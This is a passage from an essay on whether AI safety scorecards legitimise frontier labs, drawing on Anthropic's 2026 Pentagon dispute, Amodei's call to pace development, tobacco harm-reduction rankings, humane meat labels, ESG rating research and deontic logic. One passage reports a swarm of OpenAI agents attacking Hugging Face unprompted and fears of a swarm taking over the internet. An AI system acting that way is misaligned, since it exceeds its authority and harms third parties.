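Both lists can be accurate, since a company can pay for precautions and race at the same time. Mowshowitz concludes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he finds a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's staff than at other companies, but still judges their grasp of the problem woefully insufficient.

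The employees who vouch for Anthropic know it best, but many own shares in it. A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept equity in a company whose models he was supposed to help make safe. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, that he cared about what the money could do for charity and for his own life, and that he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. One Anthropic employee said he hardly thought about the value of his shares when arguing for commercially costly measures. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. An employee's praise can still be sincere and well informed, but it cannot replace an outside check.

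### The Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. They disagreed partly over whether the Pentagon could use Claude to monitor Americans and analyze their data. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #157* that the Pentagon was close to taking one of two extreme measures against the company. By March, the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from government systems. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #159* that Anthropic had challenged both decisions in court as retaliation for protected speech. OpenAI took a Pentagon contract, and Mowshowitz wrote that confidence in OpenAI had fallen as a result.

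This was a natural test of whether a name for good conduct brings in customers. The available totals for revenue are a poor way to read the result. Mowshowitz, in *AI #163*, gives Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, its current sales projected over a year:

| Time in 2026 | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | $9 billion |
| End of February | $19 billion |
| Early April | $30 billion |

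Revenue grew by roughly 45% a month before the end of February and at about the same rate afterward. So the dispute did not visibly speed up the company's growth, and the loss of government business did not visibly slow it. But many individual customers could have switched without noticeably changing these totals. If half a million people had left ChatGPT for a Claude subscription at $20 a month, they would have added $120 million a year, less than 1% of the February figure. Finding out how many people switched would require a count of subscribers who canceled one service and joined the other.

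For someone who wants a pause, customers switching from ChatGPT to Claude would be a mixed success. The switch would punish OpenAI for its conduct, but it would also pay another frontier developer. Advising people to cancel ChatGPT without subscribing to a rival would avoid that problem, but it would be asking more of them and would give up the reward that might persuade the next company to refuse.

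Anthropic deserves credit for the refusal even by a demanding standard, since it kept to its position when doing so hurt the company. However, the dispute was about how the government may use Claude, not whether Anthropic should build its successors. In the same week, the company's new responsible scaling policy took effect without the old commitment to pause. Anyone who inferred from Anthropic's firmness toward the Pentagon that it would be equally firm about stopping development would have been wrong.

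### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

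He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

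An abolitionist would find the proposal's conditions hard to accept. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted to gain time without sacrificing companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backed limits on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft and unauthorized copying of models. He still thought the 2023 campaign for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time.

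Yet he conceded that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The head of the company with the best safety grades now agreed with campaigners for a pause, who had long said that the companies were moving too fast.

Competitors responded quickly. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt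 to preserve American dominance.

It is unclear how much Anthropic's reputation contributed. Altman's promise matched the one step Anthropic had taken alone, as Amodei's theory of a race to the top predicts. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. The attack on Hugging Face had frightened people, and Coxon had resigned a few days before the essay appeared. Mowshowitz credits Coxon with the tipping point. If he is right, Anthropic helped the call to slow down partly by having employed Coxon, who was a credible critic of the company only because he had worked there and then left.

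In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader loses less from a slowdown than companies trying to catch up, and might even gain. That is a good reason for someone else to set the pace of development, though it doesn't make Amodei's warning false.

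In November Amodei proposed principles for a law, including required risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own improvement entirely. Anthropic had already shown members of Congress a draft bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Lawmakers may be more receptive when a company known for caution argues for regulation, but they still have to examine the bill itself.

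Amodei also repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction but disagreed on this point. Lifland shares Amodei's concern about China, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the United States' lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

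Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it. Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself in an interview quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's post, said that clear signs of malice in a model capable of unlimited harm would be enough to persuade him. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, and whether the world would take Anthropic's announcement as proof of danger or laugh and continue the race. A reputation for care would be most useful when the company was telling the world that nobody should go on. Carlsmith thought such a time might come, and wished he were more confident that Anthropic would then drop out.

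## Evidence from tobacco, farm animals and corporate ratings

AI scorecards date only from 2023, so their long-term effects on the companies are not yet known. Critics have argued for longer about favorable judgments of cigarette makers and animal farms, and some of those critics also wanted cigarette making or animal farming to end. Business researchers have measured how companies respond to ratings and how often raters agree.

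### Ranking cigarette companies

In September 2020 the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World published the first Tobacco Transformation Index, which ranks the world's largest tobacco companies on how far they reduce the harm their products do. Its *Index Methodology* planned to rank 15 companies every two years and monitor four goals: phasing out high-risk products, offering current users less harmful ones, keeping these alternatives away from non-smokers and young people, and doing the same in every country. The index's stated aims therefore include the end of cigarettes, while none of the AI scorecards aims to end frontier development.

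The scoring gives that aim little weight. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's Tobacco Transformation Index*, a critical page from a University of Bath website that tracks the tobacco industry, gives the weights of the 35 indicators. Product sales count for 35% of the total and capital allocation for 25%. Strategy, marketing and lobbying together count for 30%, and the products a company offers for 10%. Within sales, the ratio of less harmful to high-risk products counts nine times as much as the volume of high-risk products.

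Suppose a company sells 100 units of cigarettes and nothing else. Two years later it sells 110 units of cigarettes and 40 of e-cigarettes. Less harmful products have risen from zero to 27% of its sales, but it also sells more cigarettes. An AI company can similarly improve its grade by publishing more safety research while it trains more powerful models.

TobaccoIntelligence's *How much are tobacco companies really doing to support harm reduction?* reports that Swedish Match and Philip Morris International got the highest marks in the first edition of the index and China Tobacco came last. Swedish Match led again in 2022, followed by Philip Morris International, Altria and British American Tobacco, according to Tobacco Asia. Yet cigarettes and other high-risk combustible products still made up about 95% of the 15 companies' sales volume, and Tobacco Reporter's *Transformation Index Finds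 ‘Differentiated’ THR Progress* described progress since 2020 as limited. Two years is a short time for an industry to change what it sells, so these results are weak evidence of whether the index could work. But they do show that a company can rank second for harm reduction while its industry has made little progress on it.

Tobacco Tactics objects that the index "legitimises tobacco companies' efforts to portray themselves as responsible corporate citizens". Its main reason is that the criteria omit lobbying against tobacco control, child labor on tobacco farms, tax evasion and illegal advertising to young people. A company earns points for disclosing its policy positions, regardless of how it acts on them. Abolitionists make the same complaint about missing criteria in AI scorecards, and in the tobacco case the published weights support it.

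It is less clear whether a high rank helped any company. The foundation argued that ranking companies from "bad" to "less bad" would prevent them from using the index as promotion. Tobacco Tactics doubted this because tobacco companies had already used other indexes and awards in their publicity, but it gives no example of a company advertising its place in this one. Rossel (2020) wrote in *Encouraging Transformation*, a trade magazine article, that a good score could help tobacco companies attract new investors, but this was a hope expressed before the index's first edition came out.

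The announcement of the first edition did not lead with a winner either. Its headline, in The Guardian Nigeria's *Tobacco Transformation Index Finds Most of the 15 Largest Tobacco Companies*, was about failure, as were most headlines about the July 2026 AI Safety Index. So the tobacco index adds no proof that a good relative mark brings a company money or standing. It does give a reason to expect any benefit to be uneven, because the foundation relied mainly on shareholders to press companies for change, and nine of the companies in the first edition were privately held or state-owned.

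### What the industry's money changes

Philip Morris International funded the foundation that published the index. It gave $80 million in 2017 and announced eleven more annual payments, for a total of $960 million. The foundation, renamed Global Action to End Smoking in 2024, hired the market research company Euromonitor to design the index and score the companies. Philip Morris International also paid Euromonitor directly.

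Public health groups mostly criticized this arrangement rather than ranking itself. MyJoyOnline reported that more than 279 organizations and individuals in 50 countries signed an open letter urging the World Health Organization to reject the foundation's offer to work together. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris International's Massive Public Relations Campaign* described the foundation as part of the industry's long history of funding supposedly independent front groups. Turkey's government canceled a consultation on the index. The organizers canceled another in Thailand because of a lack of interest and amid reports that academics would boycott it.

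We can learn about AI scorecards from this case only by asking which objections would remain if a neutral donor had paid for the same index.

| Objection to the tobacco index | Would neutral funding answer it? |
|---|---|
| The company that paid for it ranked near the top | Mostly. The rank might be the same, but nobody would suspect that the company had bought it |
| The scale of product risks came from a study that the foundation paid for and no journal had reviewed | Partly. Any grader would need such a scale, and the evidence on newer products is thin |
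| Companies could comment on the data behind their preliminary scores | No, although readers might worry about it less |
| The mix of products counts for far more than the number of cigarettes sold | No |
| Companies lose nothing for lobbying against tobacco control | No |

The risk scale shows how hard it can be to tell whether money influenced a method. It gives cigarettes 100 and chewing tobacco about 11, and ten of the index's 35 indicators depend on it. The study behind the scale found heated tobacco gave off more toxins than chewing tobacco, yet the index put heated tobacco among the less harmful products and chewing tobacco among the high-risk ones. Philip Morris International sells heated tobacco under the name IQOS. A neutral grader might have made the same choice, since there were no long-term health data on heated tobacco, but readers could have believed that a neutral grader was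 guessing honestly.

Tobacco companies also sought acceptance long before anyone ranked them on harm reduction. According to Tobacco Tactics, Philip Morris funded scientists from the late 1980s in order to "restore the acceptability of smoking". In a leaked 2014 plan, the company aimed to become a "trusted and indispensable partner". If the public thinks better of such a company today, the ranking is only one of several possible causes, and probably a minor one.

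The lesson about money applies to only some AI scorecards. It fits the index from Artificial Analysis best, because industry partners helped decide which harms that index should cover first. SaferAI raises a milder concern of the same kind, because it helped G42 with its safety framework and also grades the company. The lesson about criteria applies more widely, since a grader that takes no industry money can still reward promises more than restraint.

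Some of the index's opponents publish their own rankings of governments. The Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance has graded countries in its region since 2016 on how well their smoke-free policies fit the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. An international group of tobacco control advocates publishes another index, which ranks countries by how much the industry interferes with their policies. These groups evidently don't think that ranking in itself makes smoking acceptable. They grade governments, which can restrict the industry, against a standard that the industry did not set.

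Abolitionists could copy this by grading governments on their readiness to stop frontier development. With no treaty to grade against, they would have to defend their own standard, as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute do. But nobody could read first place in such a table as praise for an AI company. Grading governments would also keep attention on government action, which has a good record against tobacco. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that measures such as taxes, smoke-free laws and advertising bans would prevent about 22 million deaths from smoking. Governments adopted those measures before the company ranking existed, so we cannot tell from their success whether the ranking would have distracted anyone.

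### Humane labels and comfortable customers

Gary Francione, a professor at Rutgers University, wants people to stop using animals altogether and has long argued that campaigns for better treatment of farm animals work against that goal. In 2012 the magazine *VegNews* invited him to debate Bruce Friedrich of Farm Sanctuary, an animal protection group, but declined to publish the result. Francione posted the text himself as Francione and Friedrich (2012), *The Abolitionist Approach and Farm Sanctuary Discuss “Happy Meat,” Abolition, and Welfare Reform*.

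Francione's argument starts with people who already feel uneasy about eating animals. In *Animal Welfare Regulation, “Happy Exploitation,” and Speciesism*, an essay on his website, The Abolitionist Approach, he writes that groups that support a reform "cannot help but" present the resulting products as morally desirable. The uneasy customer then buys eggs with a better label instead of giving up eggs. In *Killing Animals and Making Animals Suffer* (2011), on the same site, he adds that "experts" assure such customers that suffering is going down. In *Understanding the Welfarist Position* (2013), he claims that the whole trade in humane products exists "to make the public more comfortable about animal exploitation".

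This is the clearest account of legitimation in any of the disputes covered here, because it identifies who changes their mind and what they do next. It doesn't depend on the campaigners intending the result. It also explains why endorsement by critics might help an industry more than its own advertising does, because uneasy customers trust the critics.

Francione gives two more reasons not to give reforms much credit. He thinks most would happen anyway because they replace inefficient methods, such as stunning chickens with electricity instead of killing them with gas. Where a reform does raise costs, he argues in The Abolitionist Approach's *Some Clear Thinking About Animal Welfare*, it raises them too little to affect sales much, and customers who notice the price switch to cheaper animal products rather than tofu. He also thinks reforms help the industry by easing customers' consciences.

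The first of these arguments applies to AI graders whenever they credit a company for publishing a policy. Companies have followed the easier parts of the Future of Life Institute's advice, such as disclosing whistleblowing rules, and ignored the harder parts. A grader who rewards the easy changes may be rewarding changes the company would have made anyway.

Friedrich rejects Francione's argument on two grounds, according to a summary by the blogger Kazez (2013). He says that humane reforms have reduced demand for animal products, citing a study from Kansas, and he denies that the effect on demand should decide the matter. Opponents of slavery worked to stop auctioneers from separating parents and children while also working to end slavery. Few people would refuse to improve prisons for fear that voters would grow more comfortable with the death penalty, or oppose shorter hours for child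 workers because the change might delay a ban on child labor.

The empirical dispute is hard to settle from sales figures, because a fall in demand after a reform could come from the reform itself, a rise in price, or the earlier campaign that showed people what happens on farms. Only an effect of the reform itself would refute Francione, since he does not object to telling people about farms. A better test would randomly assign shoppers to see ordinary products, products with humane labels, or products with both the labels and a statement that the organization behind the labels wants people to stop eating animals. Researchers would then record what each group bought over several months and whether its members supported ending animal farming.

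The group that saw both the label and the statement would be the most relevant to AI, because it corresponds to readers of a scorecard whose author says plainly that every company fails and none should continue. If the statement canceled the label's comforting effect, abolitionists could grade companies with little fear of legitimizing them, as long as the statement always appeared with the grade. Without such a test, we have only Francione's mechanism and Friedrich's counterclaim, and neither includes a number that could be applied to AI companies.

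The mechanism would probably also work differently in frontier AI. Meat producers depend on very many customers, some of whom feel guilty, while AI companies depend more on investors, deals for computing power and a limited number of skilled researchers. The closest match for the guilty customer is a researcher who fears the technology and would build it only at a company that seemed careful enough. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that such people exist, and losing a few of them would hurt a company more than losing a few subscribers.

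Friedrich's moral argument applies well to harms that AI already causes. A rule that makes a chatbot safer for suicidal users helps them now, and an abolitionist who opposed it because it also improved the company's image would be hard to defend. The argument applies less well to extinction. Reducing the chance of extinction would help everyone alive, but nobody can observe that a safety framework has reduced it, whereas anyone can see that a cage is larger. Someone who accepts a reform despite the legitimacy it gives the company needs some way of knowing that the reform works.

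### What companies do when someone rates them

For decades, rating agencies have scored large companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, mainly for investors. Much of the research on these ratings concerns KLD, an American agency founded in 1990.

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred companies that received environmental ratings and found that those with poor ratings took steps to improve. They had expected poor ratings to prompt the strongest response, especially from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. They tested this when the rating agency extended its ratings to more companies. The companies had not chosen the timing, so changes in the newly rated ones were more likely to result from the rating than from existing plans.

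Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley later tracked the toxic emissions of companies that the agency began rating between 2001 and 2004 and of others that it left unrated. Chicago Booth reports that companies responded to being rated, whatever rating they got, and that unrated companies also changed their behavior as the agency rated more of their peers. But the effect on unrated companies appeared only in highly regulated industries. Reputational pressure may therefore work best when backed by regulation, and most AI companies face few binding rules.

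These studies support defenders of scorecards, who say that comparison gives companies a reason to improve. They are also some evidence that grades affect reputation, because a company that didn't care about its reputation would have no reason to respond. They are hard to apply to AI mainly because they measured toxic emissions, which can be measured independently of the ratings. For an AI company, the outcome that matters most is a change in the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can't measure that directly, so they would have to use policies and test results, which are what graders already score.

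Praise can have the opposite effect from criticism. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of Brigham Young University studied KLD's early ratings of corporate charity and summarized their results in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). KLD called a company generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity, and hoped that other companies would try to earn the label. The others did not respond, but the companies rated generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from a little over 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

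Lewis and Carlos think managers feared that investors would see generosity as a waste of shareholders' money, and wanted to avoid the attention. Analysts and large investors did penalize the companies with favorable ratings, though slowly. The two groups of companies had differed in their giving for many years beforehand, so it's unlikely that the generous ones were just returning to normal after an unusual year. But the average fell almost exactly to KLD's threshold, so companies may instead have learned from the rating how little would be enough. In that case the fixed threshold caused the drop in giving, and absolute standards for AI would need to be high enough that companies can't safely relax once they reach them.

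For AI, this study suggests that a good grade doesn't always benefit a company. A company whose investors dislike caution may want to avoid looking too cautious. Anthropic, though, seems to benefit from its reputation when it recruits, so it may welcome praise for its research but be less keen on praise for a promise that could stop its business. Its overall score barely changed in the year it gave up its pause commitment, so the Index is unlikely to have been a strong reason to keep the promise or to drop it.

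Low ranks don't always lead to improvement either. *Board reform versus profits*, a study of corporate governance ratings, contrasts Chatterji and Toffel's result with research on universities. Elsbach and Kramer found in 1996 that business schools ranked poorly by *BusinessWeek* tried to discredit the ranking instead of improving. Sauder and Espeland reported similar findings in 2009 from a study of law school administrators. Mistral responded the same way after it finished last in July 2026. If low ranks mainly lead companies to dispute the ranking, that supports the claim that arguing over details draws attention away from whether frontier development should stop.

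Another study, by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, compared KLD's environmental ratings with companies' actual records. KLD listed "concerns" and "strengths" separately. The concerns summed up past performance fairly well, and companies with more of them went on to pollute slightly more and break more environmental rules. The strengths, which were KLD's good marks, did not predict pollution or violations.

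This asymmetry is useful to someone who wants to criticize AI companies without helping the best of them. If good marks are much less informative than bad ones, a grader could publish only the failures, and readers would lose less than they might expect. The evidence comes from only one agency's record, and environmental violations are easier to check than preparations against loss of control. But nobody has shown that good marks on AI scorecards predict anything either.

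### Raters who disagree

Good ratings help a company's reputation more when the raters agree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. For credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, the correlation between agencies is 0.99.

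To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three sources.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labor practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Two agencies count lobbying, but one makes it more important | 6% |

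People who dispute a scorecard often attack its weights, which are easy to see and change. Berg and colleagues' result suggests that changing the weights usually makes little difference, as was the case for AI Lab Watch's top three scores. Differences in scope probably matter more among AI scorecards than among ESG ratings, because AI graders assess such different things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for instance, scores only disclosure.

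Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's general opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company in specific categories. A company that scores high in one category tends to score high in the others from the same agency, and this effect accounts for 15% of the variation in category scores. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, since a reviewer may grade several domains and knows which company they are grading. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company might grade its governance slightly more generously. If so, its reputation as the least bad lab would help produce the grades that seem to confirm that reputation. Outsiders can't check whether this happens without seeing each reviewer's grades.

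The statistics that Berg and colleagues used would mean little with so few AI companies. Three graders, AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have all scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All three put Anthropic first. The chance of that would be one in 64 if each had ranked the four at random. But they place Google DeepMind second, fourth and third, respectively. Even the agreement on Anthropic is weaker than it looks, because the institute's criteria for safety frameworks borrow heavily from SaferAI's.

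Credit ratings agree because everyone accepts that they estimate the chance that a borrower defaults, and because defaults happen often enough to show which estimates were good. AI graders have no agreed definition of what they are estimating and no comparable record to check their grades against. Their disagreement weakens the fear that good marks give a company lasting standing, since a rival can always point to another list, and equally weakens the hope that bad marks will discipline anyone. Berg and colleagues warn that companies which receive mixed signals may invest too little in improving, or may "hit the target" of one rating and "miss the point".

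Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single official standard for ESG ratings, even though it would remove the disagreement. They think the ratings still contain some useful information, and that standardizing them would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The objection is stronger for AI, where the measures are newer and nobody can yet check them against the outcome. An official grade would also look far more like permission than a nonprofit's grade would, so a mistake in it would be harder to reverse.

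## Whether ranking bad options endorses them

AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all rank Anthropic first. Even if they agreed on every other place too, whether their agreement endorses anything may have different answers for the logic of the comparison, for what readers take from it, and for what companies and governments do afterward. A defender of scorecards who says that "best" doesn't mean "good" is right about the logic, but a critic who calls the rankings an endorsement is probably talking about what readers take from them.

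### Murdering gently

An airplane with a 20% chance of crashing is better than one with a 30% chance, but nobody should board either. Ranking one option above another leaves open whether the better one is acceptable, so a ranking alone is compatible with both the reformist and the abolitionist view.

Advice about how to do a bad thing less badly seems closer to an endorsement, because it tells someone what they ought to do. Philosophers call a duty that applies only after someone breaks another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologize, and if you return library books late, you must pay a fine. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties cause problems for formal logic, and James Forrester found an especially awkward case in 1984.

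Smith ought not to murder Jones. But if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently. Most people would accept both statements. Now suppose that Smith does murder Jones. Standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, then leads to a contradiction:

1. Smith murders Jones, so he ought to murder Jones gently.
2. Nobody can murder someone gently without murdering them.
3. If something ought to happen, then whatever follows from it logically ought to happen too. (Logicians call this the inheritance rule.)
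4. So Smith ought to murder Jones.
5. But he ought not to murder Jones, and the logic doesn't allow an act to be both required and forbidden.

If this argument worked, it would prove the abolitionists' complaint, because anyone who told a company to build frontier systems more safely would also be telling it to build them.

Hardly anyone accepts that Smith ought to murder Jones, so philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some blame the inheritance rule. The rule plausibly implies that a person who ought to feed the dog and the cat ought to feed the dog, but it also implies that a person who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross had noticed this oddity decades earlier.

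Walter Sinnott-Armstrong kept the rule but took the duty to be about the manner of the act. On his reading, if there is a murder, it ought to be gentle. An act can be gentle without being a murder, so no duty to murder follows.

Robinson (2010), in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”*, gives another version of the second duty, in which it is obligatory that, if Smith murders Jones, he murders him gently. The obligation covers the whole "if" sentence, and in standard deontic logic Smith's crime doesn't turn it into a separate duty to murder gently. This removes the contradiction. But in the same logic, the ban on murder also makes it obligatory that, if Smith murders Jones, he murders him cruelly, because a man who never murders anyone complies with both rules. This version therefore doesn't distinguish gentle murder from cruel murder.

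Ranking the possible outcomes is a more useful approach for judging companies. *Session 2*, course notes hosted by Ruhr University Bochum, ranks nobody killing as the best outcome, a gentle killing as worse, and a violent killing as worse still. "Smith ought to murder gently" then means that the gentle killing is the best of the outcomes in which he murders Jones. The gentle killing is still a violation, though the notes point out that we may blame and punish it less severely than a violent one.

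A scorecard shows only the lower part of a ranking like this one. It ranks the companies from better to worse but omits the outcome that abolitionists place above all of them, in which nobody builds frontier systems. A grader could add that outcome. If Nate Soares had put "no frontier development" at the top of his 2023 list, Anthropic would have moved from first to second.

The library fine shows how a conditional duty can start to look like a permission. A borrower may decide that another week with the book is worth the money and stop thinking of the late return as wrong. Soares's proposed insurance premium for AI companies carries the same danger. In such cases the borrower's or company's attitude changes, but the duty to return the book remains.

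Two features of frontier development make the comparison with Smith less comfortable for graders. The first is timing. In another of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, you promise on Monday to see a friend on Friday, and if you break the promise you ought to apologize on Saturday. By Saturday it is too late to keep the promise, so advice can only concern the apology. An AI company can still stop development on any day. If it has a duty to stop, that duty still applies while graders advise the company on how to continue, and a grader who never mentions stopping treats the company's choice to continue as settled.

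Companies also often appeal to what their competitors do. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute noted that they would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The competitor clauses in several safety frameworks work similarly.

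Forrester's rule tells Smith what to do if he breaks his own duty, but the duty still applies. A competitor clause is a permission, because it releases a company from its duty when other companies break theirs. That permission may be justified, and Dario Amodei and Joe Carlsmith have both argued that a careful company can do some good in a race it can't stop. But the justification has to come from their arguments about the race, and it doesn't follow from Anthropic being better than xAI.

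### What readers add

The British philosopher Paul Grice explained in the 1960s how people convey more than their words strictly mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them by telling the truth, giving as much information as they need, staying relevant and being clear. When the words alone would not meet these expectations, listeners look for something else the speaker must mean, which Grice called a conversational implicature.

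In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy, and says only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends classes regularly. The teacher must know whether the student is good at philosophy and that the reader wants to be told, so the reader concludes that the student isn't.

A reader of a safety ranking can reason in the same way. Experts compared nine companies and put Anthropic first. If they thought none of the nine should be building these systems, they would have said so, because that would matter far more than the order. They gave only the order, so presumably they think at least the best company may carry on.

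A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not a logical implication. "Anthropic came first, and it should stop too" makes sense, whereas "Smith murdered Jones gently, but he didn't murder him" does not. So readers of a ranking need not come away thinking the winner is acceptable, provided that the cancellation reaches them. The inference also depends on what they know about the speaker. People who had followed Soares for years would not have taken his ranking as approval, but a newspaper reader who has never heard of the Future of Life Institute has less basis for judging whether its ranking implies approval.

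Reporters sometimes counter the impression that a ranking is an endorsement. eWeek told its readers that the grades were not certifications. The headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used "but" to connect Anthropic's first place with the fact that no company earned more than a C+. That contrast makes sense only if readers would otherwise expect the top company to have a good grade.

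A letter grade such as C+ brings assumptions from school. In the United States, an F means failure and higher grades normally earn credit. The Future of Life Institute uses a university scale on which many American colleges require an average of 2.0 to graduate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all score high enough to meet that requirement, DeepMind by 0.01 points.

The institute writes that even the strongest performers "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations". But a reader who sees only the C+ has to interpret it by the standards of school, where a C+ is a mediocre pass.

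An F has a related problem, because it implies that passing is possible. Schools design courses that students can pass, and those who fail can usually try again, so people take an F as a reason to work harder rather than to abolish the subject. The Future of Life Institute's offer to show companies how to raise their scores is consistent with this reading of an F. But the reading is misleading if, as many abolitionists think, no company could pass with anything like present methods. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* has a similar scale, from A for the "gold standard" to F for "substandard", and a reader who knew only those two labels would probably take a C to mean that a framework was up to standard.

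Still, school grades are good at conveying embarrassment. Kulp opened his article on the December 2025 Index by calling it a report card that tech companies wouldn't want to "stick on the fridge". Headlines about the same grades can also have opposite emphases. The Future of Life Institute's list of coverage of its first edition includes a TIME headline about which companies were "the Safest—and Least Safe" and an IEEE Spectrum headline about leading companies receiving "Lousy Grades".

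In his footnote for MIRI, Soares described some of the companies with the phrase "a much higher F". Schools don't give higher and lower Fs. On the institute's scale every F counts as zero, so if Soares had sat on its panel and failed every company in every domain, his grades wouldn't have ranked them. Grice noticed that speakers often break a conversational rule openly so that the listener will ask why, and Soares does the same here. The reader realizes that he wants to compare the companies without passing any of them. As with "less reckless", nobody can quote the praise without also quoting the failing grade.

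The institute's table unintentionally contains something similar, since its three failing companies have different scores. xAI scored highest of the three, but few readers would consider that an achievement.

SaferAI's labels from 2024 have no pass mark, so "weak" doesn't suggest that a company has passed. It does suggest that the company has some risk management and that the remedy is to strengthen it. It also leaves open whether the risk management is too weak to be acceptable. Readers who assume that SaferAI would have used a harsher word in that case may conclude that it is acceptable. "Inadequate", which SaferAI's researchers use in their paper, is a better word because it refers to a level that the company has not reached, although it also leaves open what should happen next.

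The choice of adjective can imply a judgment before anyone gives a grade. We can ask how tall a short person is, but asking how short someone is assumes that they are short. Zvi Mowshowitz's question in *On the UK Summit*, "who is being how responsible", is neutral like "how tall", while "who is being how reckless" would have assumed that all the companies were reckless. A grader who believes they are could publish an index of danger instead of safety. The order would be the same, but Anthropic would have the lowest danger score of the nine companies, which would be awkward to advertise. However, readers who don't already share the grader's view may dismiss the index as propaganda.

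We can use Grice's account to work out which conclusions a reader could reasonably draw from a grade, but not how many readers draw them or whether those readers then think better of frontier development.

### An invented example

Telling Smith to be gentle does no harm if he is going to murder Jones anyway, but if he is wavering and the advice eases his conscience enough for him to go ahead, Jones dies because of it. Scoring AI companies is a similar gamble, and some arithmetic with invented numbers shows what the outcome depends on.

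Companies A, B and C carry independent risks of causing a catastrophe of 10%, 20% and 30%. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 1 − 0.504 = 0.496, or about 50%.

Now someone begins to score them, and each company responds by cutting its risk by a tenth, to 9%, 18% and 27%. The chance becomes

1 − (0.91 × 0.82 × 0.73) = 0.455, or about 46%.

The ranking hasn't changed, and A is still the least bad lab, but the total risk has fallen by about 4 percentage points. If A alone had shut down and scoring had never begun, the total would have fallen to 44%, so the best company adds more risk than scoring removes from all three. Even if a race to the top made B and C as safe as A, the chance of catastrophe would still be 27%.

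Suppose next that there is a 20% chance of a halt that stops all three companies in time. Without scoring, the overall chance of catastrophe is 80% of 49.6%, or 39.7%. The effect of scoring on this figure depends on how it changes the chance of a halt.

| | Chance of a halt | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 20% | 39.7% |
| Scoring doesn't affect the chance of a halt | 20% | 36.4% |
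| Scoring makes a halt somewhat less likely | 12.8% | 39.7% |
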